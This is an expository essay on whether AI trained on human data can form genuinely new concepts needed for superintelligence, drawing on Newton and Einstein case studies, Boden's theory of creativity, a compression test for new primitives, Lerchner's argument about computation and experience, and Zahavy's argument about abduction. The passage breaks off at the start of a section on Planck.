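# Whether superintelligent AI needs concepts that humans do not have

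## What counts as a new concept, and where AI systems get theirs

A concept, or abstraction, is a reusable idea that picks out what many cases share, as "number" applies to apples, chairs and people. The leading AI systems of 2026 learn mostly from human-made text, computer code, and problems whose answers people know how to check. Some researchers think this confines the systems to concepts people already have, and expect progress to slow once AI has to form its own. Others reply that the systems already go beyond their sources, or that AI could far outperform humanity with human concepts alone.

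Suppose a developer trained a model on every text that existed in 1680, seven years before Isaac Newton published the *Principia*. Could the model arrive at universal gravitation, the idea that every piece of matter attracts every other?

Some of the steps toward Newton's law of gravitation had already been published. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* traces the inverse-square law to two earlier results. Christiaan Huygens had shown in 1673 that the force holding a body on a circular path varies as *r*/*T*², where *r* is the radius and *T* is the time one circuit takes. Johannes Kepler had found that for the planets *T*² grows as *r*³. Substituting *r*³ for *T*² gives a force that varies as *r*/*r*³, or 1/*r*². A reader with both books could do this in two lines, and a 1680 model might well do it too. Robert Hooke had also published,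 in 1674, the supposition that all celestial bodies attract one another, but he gave no law for the strength of the attraction.

Newton's additions are harder to find in the texts of 1680. He defined mass as a measurable quantity, coined the term "centripetal force", and proposed that a single attraction acts between all the parts of all bodies, with no mechanism to transmit it. Able contemporaries objected to this last idea. Huygens accepted that the gravity felt on Earth reaches the Moon and is the same in kind as the force that holds the planets in orbit, but in 1690 he still refused to believe that all the small parts of bodies attract one another, because no principle of mechanics could explain it. Scientific American's *How the Modern Physics was invented in the 17th century, part 3* argues that Galileo, decades earlier, could have reached universal attraction from his own work on projectiles,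 but that he rejected attraction as an explanation of the solar system. So a thinker could have most of the ideas needed for a concept and still not form it, or reject it. Whether the 1680 model succeeds therefore depends a good deal on which part of Newton's achievement it is asked to produce.

The wider debate runs together three claims:

1. Training on human products ties AI models to human concepts.
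2. Superintelligence needs concepts that humans do not have.
3. Having to form such concepts would slow AI progress.

One can accept any of these claims and deny the next. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls the possible confinement to human frameworks an "abstraction barrier" and discusses it in conditional terms throughout. According to the report, even if the barrier held every single system near human level, very large collectives of such systems might still become superintelligent. In its account, progress would slow only if reaching superintelligence requires forming concepts from raw observation and then testing them against the physical world. The claims also need different evidence. Experiments on models can show whether training ties them to human concepts, but whether superintelligence needs concepts beyond those depends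 on what one expects a superintelligence to do.

On that point Genewein and colleagues are fairly specific. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) they mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of these already, since current models are. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest, which rules out programs such as AlphaGo that excel in one domain. As a rough minimum, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence reliably does better than such a group, and does it perhaps ten times faster. (The date stops the experts from winning by building a superintelligence first.)

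This definition doesn't mention concepts, and a system that outperformed the experts through speed and memory alone would qualify. But a field of that size, given ten years, sometimes comes up with a new concept. If a problem requires one, a system that cannot form it will lose to the experts on that problem, and the definition allows very few such losses.

### How a current model is built

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining. A neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across an enormous body of text.

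A network forms its own internal representations during pretraining, which favours them only so far as they improve prediction of the training data. For example, a network can predict a physics textbook more easily if it has a representation that functions as the concept of force. But the people who wrote the textbook already had that concept, and it shaped their sentences. This is why Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, accept that models form concepts but call those concepts inherited.

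After pretraining, models go through further stages called post-training. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times. A verifier, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics, checks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Genewein and colleagues note that this kind of training has started to play a major role. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, says that improvements increasingly come from post-training.

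In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts supply the data, and a successful attempt need not resemble anything a person has written. Human concepts still influence training, but in more limited ways. The pretrained model determines what the system tries first, people or models trained on people's work choose the problems, and the verifier imposes a language and a standard of success. A proof checker will accept any valid proof, including one that defines objects no mathematician has thought of, but the theorem to prove is usually stated in the terms of existing mathematics. Researchers disagree about how far rewards for solving such problems push a model towards concepts of its own, and Cao and Yang doubt that a fixed verifier could recognise the worth of a new concept at all.

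### Recombining, exploring and changing the framework

A new idea need not be a new concept. Recent papers on AI and creativity tend to use distinctions drawn by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) describes three ways people come up with something new.

*Combination* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, without adding any new basic concepts. For example, William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and his readers already knew about hearts and pumps.

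*Exploration* means finding out what the rules allow within what Boden calls a conceptual space, an accepted way of thinking whose rules are often unstated. After chemists accepted that carbon atoms can form rings, they spent many years exploring the aromatic compounds, a large family of molecules related to benzene.

*Transformation* changes the rules. Before Friedrich von Kekulé, chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Kekulé proposed that the string could close into a ring, and others then explored aromatic compounds that had been unthinkable under the old rule.

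Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is blurred. Any change of rule, however slight, permits something the old rules did not, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. The AI researcher Alan Bundy raised a sharper objection in a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). He argued that transformation is just exploration one level up. Rugby players explore what the rules permit, while the board that revises the rules explores a space of possible rules, guided by safety and the pleasure of spectators. Bundy concluded that a program that changes its own rules normally does so inside a higher space that a programmer laid out, and that laying it out was the hard part. Boden answers that exploration leaves all the initial rules of the search alone, whereas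 transformation changes at least one of them. That preserves the distinction, but Bundy's question about who built the higher space still applies to any AI system said to have changed its framework.

In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three for computers, because they lacked an adult's rich store of associations. Pretraining has since given models such a store. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests how well they use it by asking them to find associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress. The 35 models in the benchmark's current version, including GPT-6 Astra, scored on average 10 to 16 percentage points higher on associations and analogies than on blends. Few people now doubt that models can recombine ideas in these ways, and the remaining argument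 is about changes of framework.

Such a change often introduces a conceptual primitive, a basic concept that people use to build other descriptions without defining it in terms of the other concepts in use. "Mass" in the *Principia* comes close. But the change need not introduce a new word or symbol. In 1895 Hendrik Lorentz's equations for moving bodies contained a quantity called local time, *t*′ = *t* − *ux*/*c*², where *u* is a speed, *x* a position and *c* the speed of light. Lorentz regarded it as a mathematical device. *How are scientific concepts birthed?* follows one historical reconstruction of how Albert Einstein reinterpreted it. Local time helped explain stellar aberration, a shift in the apparent position of stars caused by the Earth's motion. Einstein reasoned that because astronomers observe this shift, local time could not be wholly artificial and might simply be time. A search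 of Einstein's work for unfamiliar symbols would miss this change in meaning. Cao and Yang therefore count a stable new meaning for an old symbol as a new concept, and anyone who looks for new concepts in an AI's output has to do the same.

### A formal test for a useful primitive

Novelty is cheap in one respect: a program can attach a fresh label to any random collection of things. Cao and Yang therefore propose a test of whether a new primitive earns its place. They measure in description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down in a given language. For each task in a family, take the shortest solution that a search can find within a fixed budget, and count the length as infinite if the search finds none. The primitive has to meet two conditions:

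- **Amortised compression.** The length of the primitive, plus the total length of the solutions that can use it, is less than the total length of the solutions without it. In symbols, L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), where π is the primitive, f runs over the tasks, and L and L′ are lengths before and after its addition.
- **Feasibility extension.** Some task that had no solution within the budget now has one.

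As an invented example, suppose a search has a budget of 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so the search can cover solutions of up to roughly 40 bits. The family has twenty tasks that need 36 bits each and one harder task that needs 48. Suppose we then add a primitive that takes 100 bits to define.

| | Without the primitive | With the primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the primitive | 0 bits | 100 bits |
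| Twenty ordinary tasks | 20 × 36 = 720 bits | 20 × 28 = 560 bits |
| Total | 720 bits | 660 bits |
| The harder task | 48 bits, out of reach | 38 bits, within reach |

The primitive saves 8 bits per task. Over twelve tasks it saves 96 bits, fewer than adding the primitive requires, but a thirteenth task brings the saving to 104 bits, enough to offset the addition. The harder task would have taken 2⁴⁸ tries, or 256 times the budget. At 38 bits, it takes 2³⁸ tries, a quarter of the budget.

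The totals have to leave out the harder task. Cao and Yang write the compression condition as a sum over the whole family, but a task without a solution counts as infinite, so a single one makes the right-hand side infinite. Any primitive that leaves no task unsolved then passes, however long it is. If some task still has no solution after the primitive is added, both sides are infinite and nothing can pass. For example, a "primitive" that is just the 48-bit answer to the harder task, written out and named, meets both conditions as they stand, even though it helps with no other task. The remedy is to compute the compression condition only over tasks that are solvable both before and after the primitive is added. The memorised answer then adds 48 bits, saves none, and fails, while the 100-bit primitive still passes by 660 to 720.

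Software already tests, on a small scale, whether a new concept is useful enough to justify the complexity it adds. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) describes DreamCoder, a 2021 program that alternates between two phases. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve its tasks. While "asleep", it extracts expressions that recur in the successful programs and adds one to its library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the programs. *Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to language models, adding a new internal concept only if the improvement on the task outweighs a penalty for complexity. Cao and Yang accept DreamCoder as a case of vocabulary growth, but a bounded one, because people supply the formal language, the tasks and the evaluator.

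However, copying fragments of old solutions would not produce the example's 100-bit primitive, because no fragment of a 36-bit solution is that long. A blind search for it would take 2¹⁰⁰ tries. The test only determines whether a primitive is worth having once somebody has it. Most of the disagreement about AI is over how anyone would find one.

The verdict also depends on which tasks belong to the family. A learner who has met twelve of the twenty tasks will discard the primitive if they count only those twelve, but keep it if they expect eight more. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) tests whether people choose abstractions with future tasks in mind, by tracking which reusable "helpers" they save while building geometric patterns. A concept can take decades to succeed on some tasks, as universal gravitation did. Newton used it to derive the motions of planets,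 comets, the Moon and the tides, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory was off by a factor of two on one feature of the Moon's orbit, and a good account of the Moon came only around 1750. Huygens's doubts in 1690 were therefore understandable, given the tasks available then.

### New to the model and new to humanity

Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out something already in textbooks still had to think of it. Testing AI for these two kinds of novelty requires different experiments, and success in one does not imply success in the other.

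To test whether a model can reach a concept that is new to it, a researcher withholds a known concept from the training data and sees whether the model arrives at it anyway. The 1680 model is one such test. Another is *can a language model discover heliocentrism*, which trained a language model on astronomy from before Copernicus, with explicit references to a Sun-centred system removed. Because the concept is already known, the researcher can recognise success, but a stray hint left in the data could give the answer away. Success without such leakage would be direct evidence against the claim that training limits a model to the concepts in its data, although the concept it reached would be one that humans already have.

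One can test whether AI forms concepts new to humanity by training a model on everything available and looking for a concept that nobody has had. This test bears more closely on superintelligence, but there are no known answers to check against, and a result can be new to the world without containing a new concept. A new proof, for example, may consist entirely of known ideas in an unfamiliar order. Failure is also hard to interpret. Boden recalls the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", the habit of declaring AI a failure because it does not match the best human thinking. A model that forms no new concept may be limited by its training data, or it may only have failed to do something that almost no one does, even after reading the same books.

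## The argument that human data sets a ceiling

Genewein and colleagues give a reason to suspect the training data. Their discussion of the abstraction barrier is a short part of a long report, which fourteen authors published in June 2026 and revised in November, and they don't set it out as a formal argument. Put into steps, it comes to roughly this:

1. Current models take their concepts from human-made data. The people who made the data had extracted those concepts from the world, by observing it and testing their ideas.
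2. The models have no mechanism for extracting such concepts themselves.
3. The rapid rise in benchmark scores probably shows mastery of knowledge that people have already defined and can check. It is therefore weak evidence that AI will outgrow human reasoning as fast as it has caught up with it.
4. A single AI system may therefore level off near human level, and owe whatever superhuman abilities it has to speed and memory.

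It is hard to dispute that models inherit human concepts, at least in pretraining, but a learner can inherit concepts and still form others. Physics students also learn "force" from a textbook, and a few of them later add to physics. So the argument depends mostly on the claim that models have no mechanism for extracting concepts, and Genewein and colleagues offer little direct evidence for it. They write that current models cannot discover "force" or "causality" from scratch, but no single person has done that either. By their own account, societies took millennia to reach our present understanding of the world, so they are comparing one trained model with the entire history of human thought.

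Even a model that could form a new concept might gain little from it in pretraining, because the people who wrote the data already described the world in human concepts. Genewein and colleagues also report a different worry from the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People can take in and give out far less information than their brains process, so they have to think and talk in compact abstractions. Computers with fast input and output are under less pressure to do so, and might never learn to form good abstractions. Or they might form finer-grained abstractions unlike ours, in which case human concepts would not limit them.

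A benchmark made of questions with known answers can give the same score to a system confined to human concepts and to one that could go beyond them. High scores therefore neither refute nor support the barrier, and AI's progress in a few years from failing exams to passing nearly all of them doesn't show that it will keep improving at the same speed. Results outside benchmarks are harder to set aside. Genewein and colleagues mention AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised expert commentators in a 2016 Go match, along with predicted protein structures and automated proofs of new theorems. They suggest that these achievements belong mostly to what Boden calls combination and exploration. That may be right, but her border between exploration and transformation is so blurred that someone would have to argue it case by case.

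A lack of new concepts also does not by itself keep a system near human level. Each person knows only a small share of humanity's concepts, so a system that had them all might far surpass the best individual without adding any. Genewein and colleagues write that the barrier "could potentially" cap a single system, and they list it as one of seven possible bottlenecks, alongside a shortage of training data, the cost of computing power and deliberate slowdowns. They think it is hard to say which of the seven would halt progress for years and which would only slow it. They name two ways around the barrier: running many systems together, and shifting towards interactive and reinforcement learning. In their research agenda, they list as an open question whether human conceptual frameworks limit today's large-scale pretraining at all.

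### The model that never read Newton

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment much like the 1680 model, but its target is more distant. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as many tokens as today's models get, but restricted the content to pre-industrial, pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge. They consider it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, let alone to quantum mechanics. The model would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

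They are very likely right about the outcome, but everyone alive in 1680 would have failed too. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, 228 years after the *Principia*. In between, people developed the missing concepts, each building on earlier ones, and made measurements that no text from 1680 contains. Astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and physicists measured the light that hot bodies give off, which led Max Planck to the first quantum hypothesis in 1900. The model in the thought experiment has none of these results and no instruments to obtain them.

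The model would therefore fail whether or not it could form concepts. A gifted scholar of 1680, locked in the same library without instruments or colleagues, would also fail to produce general relativity, and nobody would infer from this that people cannot form concepts. The thought experiment supports the claim that today's models draw on a long human effort, but it gives very little evidence about whether a model could have contributed to that effort.

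A better test would ask for a discovery closer to what was known when the model's training texts were written. One could ask the 1680 model for universal gravitation, which people with the same books reached within a few years. One could also train a model on later texts, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in 2025 remarks that Genewein and colleagues quote. He asked whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s, and thought the answer at the time was clearly no. This test would not require the model to make up for centuries of missing work, since a person succeeded from the same starting point. But it still measures the model against Einstein, and so invites the fallacy that Papert warned about.

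A model could also fail because it cannot run experiments. Newton's successors could point a telescope at whatever puzzled them and publish what they saw for others to use. A fairer comparison with human history would let many models experiment and publish over a long period, with each generation reading what the last had written.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Genewein and colleagues credit one of their co-authors with the claim that models have no mechanism for forming concepts. They say it rests on the philosophical view that computation alone cannot discover a new conceptual primitive. On this view, discovering one takes an experiencing agent who connects physical reality with symbols. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) develops the view in detail, but it argues against computational functionalism, the theory that a system is conscious if it runs the right computation, whatever it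 is made of.

Lerchner starts from the usual account of what it means for a device to run a computation. The device moves from physical state *p* to *p*′ under the laws of physics, while the computation moves from abstract state *A* to *A*′ under its own rules. The device implements the computation if there is a mapping *f* such that *f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′. Lerchner asks where the abstract states and the mapping come from.

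He answers that the abstract states are concepts, and that concepts begin in experience. Someone sees many red things, filters out their differences, and keeps what they have in common. This is a physical process that uses the organism's energy, and its result exists only in that organism.

Somebody, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker, also has to supply the mapping. A transistor settles at a stable voltage by itself, which he calls discretisation and counts as ordinary physics. Treating all the voltages around that level as one symbol, such as "1", is a further step, which he calls alphabetisation. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it doesn't change the computation because the mapmaker has decided to ignore it.

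A simple circuit illustrates Lerchner's point. Its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the circuit computes AND, but if low stands for 1, the same circuit computes OR, because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Lerchner's own example is a device that steps through a series of voltages. One person could read them as a melody and another as stock prices, and nothing in the voltages favours either reading.

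Lerchner concludes that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. On his view, a computation can't produce an experiencing subject, because it needs one to count as a computation. He allows that a synthetic system might be conscious if it had the right physical constitution, but its program would not be what made it conscious.

Lerchner argues that grouping data by similarity is not enough to form a concept. A clustering algorithm, which works without labels, might well put all the red images in one group. In his view, the centre of that group is a compressed address in a space of numbers, and it becomes a concept only for a subject who has experienced red. He takes a similar view of combining concepts. A person who has the concepts "red" and "whale" can imagine a flying red whale. AI, he writes, can flawlessly simulate the rules of such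 combinations but lacks the building blocks, which come from experience.

### Whether a concept needs someone to experience it

The obvious objection is that a system could use what many cases have in common to predict and act, whether or not it experiences anything. For example, a program might find a quantity that stays constant along every planet's orbit and use it to predict the path of a new planet. *Computation Enables Action*, a critique of Lerchner's paper on the forum LessWrong, quotes Alex Bogdan's complaint that Lerchner's paper treats having a concept as though it required consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". Lerchner has a partial reply. He grants that neural networks can capture complex relations accurately, but says that mistaking this accuracy for meaning confuses the structure of a representation with the reality behind it. He can reserve the word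 "concept" for what a conscious subject holds, but then we need another word for the program's useful quantity, and the debate over AI progress is about such quantities.

Other objections concern whether computation needs a mapmaker. Neural networks, for instance, seem to work with smoothly varying quantities, not symbols that someone has to assign. Lerchner answers that every such quantity in a digital computer is a floating-point number, drawn from a finite set that engineers fixed in advance. Even with an analogue chip, someone has to decide which physical quantity counts as the readout.

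The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and others hold that computation belongs to the mechanism itself, because the way its parts are organised determines which states count as distinct. Lerchner replies that grouping those states into an alphabet still requires someone outside the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) agree with Lerchner in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They argue that requiring the parts of a computational model to correspond to parts of the mechanism narrows down the possible descriptions, but that the physical facts still don't determine where the system ends or which of its states count as distinct.

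Even if they are right, the circuit in the earlier example behaves the same under both readings. If its output controls a heater, the heater comes on when both inputs are high, whether we call the circuit AND or OR. A forecast of AI progress is about what systems can do, and the choice of reading doesn't change that.

Bishop and Nasuto trace the argument about robots to John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them. Critics proposed putting the room inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that the symbols would connect to things in the world. Searle replied that the camera would only supply more symbols. Lerchner makes the same point by following a signal through a robot. Sensors turn heat or light into voltages and then into numbers, a program turns these numbers into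 other numbers, and motors turn the result into movement. The program handles only numbers, and connecting it to sensors doesn't change that, just as connecting a weather model to live sensors doesn't turn it into the atmosphere.

Lerchner agrees, however, that a robot solves one part of the problem, since its symbols refer to an external stream of physical data. This is a large concession on the abstraction barrier, because a system needs such symbols to check a new concept against the world.

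Lerchner also distinguishes simulating a process from carrying it out. A computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. *Computation Enables Action* objects that thinking is itself information processing, so a machine that processes information in the right way is actually thinking, and can pick up a cup or hold a conversation as a result. Lerchner anticipates this objection and answers that it assumes mental states are nothing more than information. That is a fair answer about consciousness, but scientists usually want a new concept to give them something they can write down, such as a definition, a law or a prediction, and a computer can output all of these. Astronomers could have used the *Principia* even if an unconscious machine had written it instead of Newton.

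### When good performance requires an internal model

Some mathematical results address when a system must contain useful predictive structure, and they assume nothing about experience. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), a goal-directed agent can behave flexibly only if it has learned a model that predicts its environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that do well only on average and choose partly at random.

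The proof turns prediction into a series of bets. Before trying an action *n* times, the agent bets on whether a certain outcome will occur at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and it makes one such bet for every *k* from 0 to *n*. If the true probability of the outcome is 30% and *n* is 100, an agent that always takes the better side will bet on "more than *k*" up to *k* = 29 and on "at most *k*" from *k* = 30 upwards. Nayebi's formula uses the switching point to estimate the probability, here as (30 − ½)/100 = 0.295. Anyone who saw all the bets could recover a figure close to the truth, so the agent's choices must contain that information.

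Real agents sometimes take the worse side. Let δ be the share of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up, averaged over the bets. The average error of the estimates is then at most

*t*/√*n* + δ/*c*,

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The constants *t* and *c* depend on how far from even a bet must be before the proof treats it as clear-cut. If one side has to win at least 75% of the time, *t* is about 1.73 and *c* about 0.67. An agent that gives up 2% and bets on 10,000 tries then has an average error of at most about 0.017 + 0.03, or roughly 0.05, leaving out the remainder.

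This result applies to an agent that sees the full state of its environment, already divided into distinct states. Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of their environment. To do well, such an agent must use its memory to distinguish histories that currently look alike but require clearly different predictions. That is closer to forming a concept, because no single observation supplies the distinction. However, the theorems don't establish whether a given training method will produce an agent this good, and the structure they guarantee may not be compact or easy to reuse elsewhere.

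These theorems also have a limit that supports the case for a barrier. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to draw distinctions that its goals never test. If people set all the tasks, and human concepts are enough to do well on them, training puts little pressure on a model to develop others. This would also be a human ceiling, and one can believe in it without holding any view about consciousness.

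### The barrier without the mapmaker

AIXI, which Genewein and colleagues themselves describe, makes the strongest reading of Lerchner's view hard to accept. It is a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and acts on the result. No computer can run it exactly, but programs can approximate it, and in theory the approximations would move towards universal intelligence as computing power grew. If so, computation can find whatever structure prediction requires without anyone having to experience anything. In practice, a brute-force search of this kind soon needs an infeasible amount of computation, so the systems people actually build could still face a barrier.

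The forecast about AI progress needs only the empirical premise that systems trained mainly on human products don't, in practice, form useful new concepts. This may be because writers leave out observations that don't fit their concepts, and a new concept would have to come from those observations. Someone could accept this premise and still think Lerchner is quite wrong about consciousness. Lerchner's argument is also compatible with unconscious machines transforming physics. In his paper, he describes future AGI as "a powerful, but inherently non-sentient tool" and expects AI to build increasingly accurate predictive maps.

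What could remove the barrier depends on which version of it is meant. If computation as such cannot discover concepts, reinforcement learning won't help, and neither will a robot body, because its controller is still a program on a chip. Yet Genewein and colleagues suggest interactive learning and reinforcement learning as remedies. They also group the barrier with hallucinations and other weaknesses of current systems, and remark that all of these have lessened to some degree in newer models. These remarks make sense if the barrier is a practical shortcoming of present training methods, but not if it is a limit on computation as such.

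*Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026), a computer-vision paper, claims evidence for the barrier. It tested two common types of image classifier on a specially constructed task with images of increasing size. Both types did well on small images, which the paper attributes to memorisation. At a critical size their accuracy collapsed to around 50%, no better than guessing, and it did not recover at any larger size tested. The classifiers failed to learn the distinction from examples, but they might have failed in the same way wherever their training data came from. To show that human data sets the ceiling, an experiment would have to vary the source of the data and keep the learning method the same.

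## Three further arguments that language models cannot originate concepts

Three other arguments from 2026 reach a similar conclusion. One attributes the limit to the kinds of inference a model can make, another to the tests that reward it, and the third to the conversations it does not take part in.

### The jump to general relativity

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have mastered only two of the three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce illustrated them with a bag of beans. If every bean in the bag is white, we know by *deduction* that any handful from it is white. If several handfuls from a bag are white, we infer by *induction* that the whole bag probably is. If we find white beans on a table next to a bag of white beans, we guess by *abduction* that they came from the bag, because that would explain them.

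Zahavy extends abduction to include inventing a new rule. His argument depends on this extension, because guessing where some beans came from takes no new concept, and models can make guesses of that sort. He grants that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five pairs of grids, already require an abductive leap. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks a model can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but cannot invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

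His case study is general relativity. Einstein could not have deduced its axioms, since deduction needs axioms to start from. Zahavy argues that induction could not have supplied them either, because Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce. Experiments had shown that a body's inertial mass (its resistance to being accelerated) equals its gravitational mass (which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it) to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turned 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, so the discrepancy was less than a ten-millionth of its motion.

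This is a difficulty for the view that discovery is a kind of data compression, a search for the shortest description of what we have observed. Astronomers explained Mercury's orbit by supposing that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. Zahavy suspects that a compression program would have done much the same. An extra planet adds only a few numbers to the description, whereas curved spacetime requires a new geometry before it can shorten the description.

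Zahavy traces the new axioms to a thought Einstein had in 1907, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He develops the idea with a related example, in which a physicist is in a sealed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor moves up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. From the inside, this is just like standing in a gravitational field. Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically equivalent. Zahavy calls this step "manipulative abduction", a term from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani for reasoning by acting on a model, here an imagined one. Zahavy argues that the step drew on remembered physical sensation, which a language model doesn't have.

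Zahavy thinks machines could do much of the remaining work. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak, static fields. Correcting this mistake took two more years. Zahavy thinks a current model starting from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and could catch such a mistake by experimenting with which assumptions to drop.

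The claim about missing error holds for the measurements, but the theories contradicted each other. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the literature for contradictions could flag such a conflict, but replies that finding a bug is different from fixing it. That is fair, but the conflict would still have given a model a reason to look for new axioms, so the argument depends mainly on the box.

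Bodily imagination's contribution there is unclear. Newton's mechanics predicts that loose objects in the box will seem to fall together, and a student can work this out without having felt anything. Einstein went further by treating the equivalence as a law for all of physics, including light. This implies that gravity bends light, which nobody has felt happen. The evidence that sensation gave Einstein the idea is largely his own testimony, including his remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. Sensation may well have suggested the idea to him, but that doesn't show that nothing else could have.

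In a blog post replying to Zahavy, Yong Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's field equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, by treating gravity as a force carried by a massless spin-2 particle. Most of that derivation is deductive, but quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, and Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes an actual episode in which a model that accepts images was given a diagram from research on gravitational waves. The model proposed that the central mathematical structure was the same one that cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted shapes of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer calls such a step identity abduction, which means inferring that two structures from separate fields are one object and stating explicitly which parts correspond. He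 presents the episode as proof that this can happen without a body, but makes no claim about how often it does. The step could be called recombination because both structures already existed, but the equivalence principle also identifies two things that physicists already had. Anyone who dismisses Farmer's example on this ground has to explain why Einstein's step was different.

### A small test of the jump

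In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested part of the dispute experimentally. They asked whether a model can give up the answer it would normally give when that answer breaks a rule.

In the simplest of their puzzles, a hidden set lies between one input and one output. With no further conditions, the natural answer is a set with one element. The full puzzle allows at most three elements and adds an operation on the set. The operation must change something, undo itself when repeated, and leave alone the element that the input leads to. The only structure that fits has one element that stays put and two that swap places. The researchers wrote the puzzles in made-up vocabulary and proved for each that the natural answers fail and exactly one other structure works.

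On the main set of puzzles, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rules. With the rules, they found the correct structure in 159 of 162 trials. Two older models that answer without writing out their reasoning solved at most 3% of the puzzles in any family, and nearly always broke a rule. All fourteen models together gave the natural answer only once in 13,300 answers under the rules.

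So models can depart from their default, at least on a small scale. But the puzzle includes the rules and the form of the answer, whereas nobody gave Einstein the corresponding rules. A simple program can solve the smaller puzzles by checking every possibility. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that proposing the constraints and the space of answers is the larger part of the jump, and that they did not test it.

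### Images, simulators and tools

Many current models take images as well as text, and they can write and run their own simulations. Images alone would not satisfy Zahavy, who says that a video generator shows an apple falling because unsupported apples usually fall in its training data. He is more hopeful about Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates a world that a user can act in, because an AI could use something like it to simulate cutting the elevator's cable and see what happens.

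A model that writes code can already do this crudely. It can write a simulation of a box and some loose objects, remove the box's support and run the program. Such a program contains only the physics its author put in, so one could object that it cannot reveal an unknown law. But Einstein's imagined box also contained only what he knew. If a thought experiment can lead to a new axiom without new data, the model's own simulation may be enough. The argument therefore applies at most to models that only read, and Zahavy would have to explain what a learned world model adds to a programmed simulation.

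Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that language models rely on what people have already written, while people can hold a belief that the existing evidence counts against and then produce new evidence. Their example is powered flight, which eminent scientists around 1900 thought impossible or very remote. A model trained on those scientists' writings would presumably have given the same answer. The Wright brothers split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each. But the evidence available at the time also included birds and Otto Lilienthal's many successful glides in the 1890s. A model could have picked out that evidence if someone had asked it how flight might work, instead of whether experts expected it. The Wrights' larger advantage over a model was that they could build a wind tunnel and run experiments in it.

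### Planck and the price of being wrong

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, accept most of Zahavy's framework. They use Peirce's three kinds of inference, and they agree that neither induction nor deduction yields a new axiom and that current language models lack what is needed to produce one. But they disagree with Zahavy about what is missing. They argue that Max Planck's quantum hypothesis of 1900 needed no imagined bodily experience.

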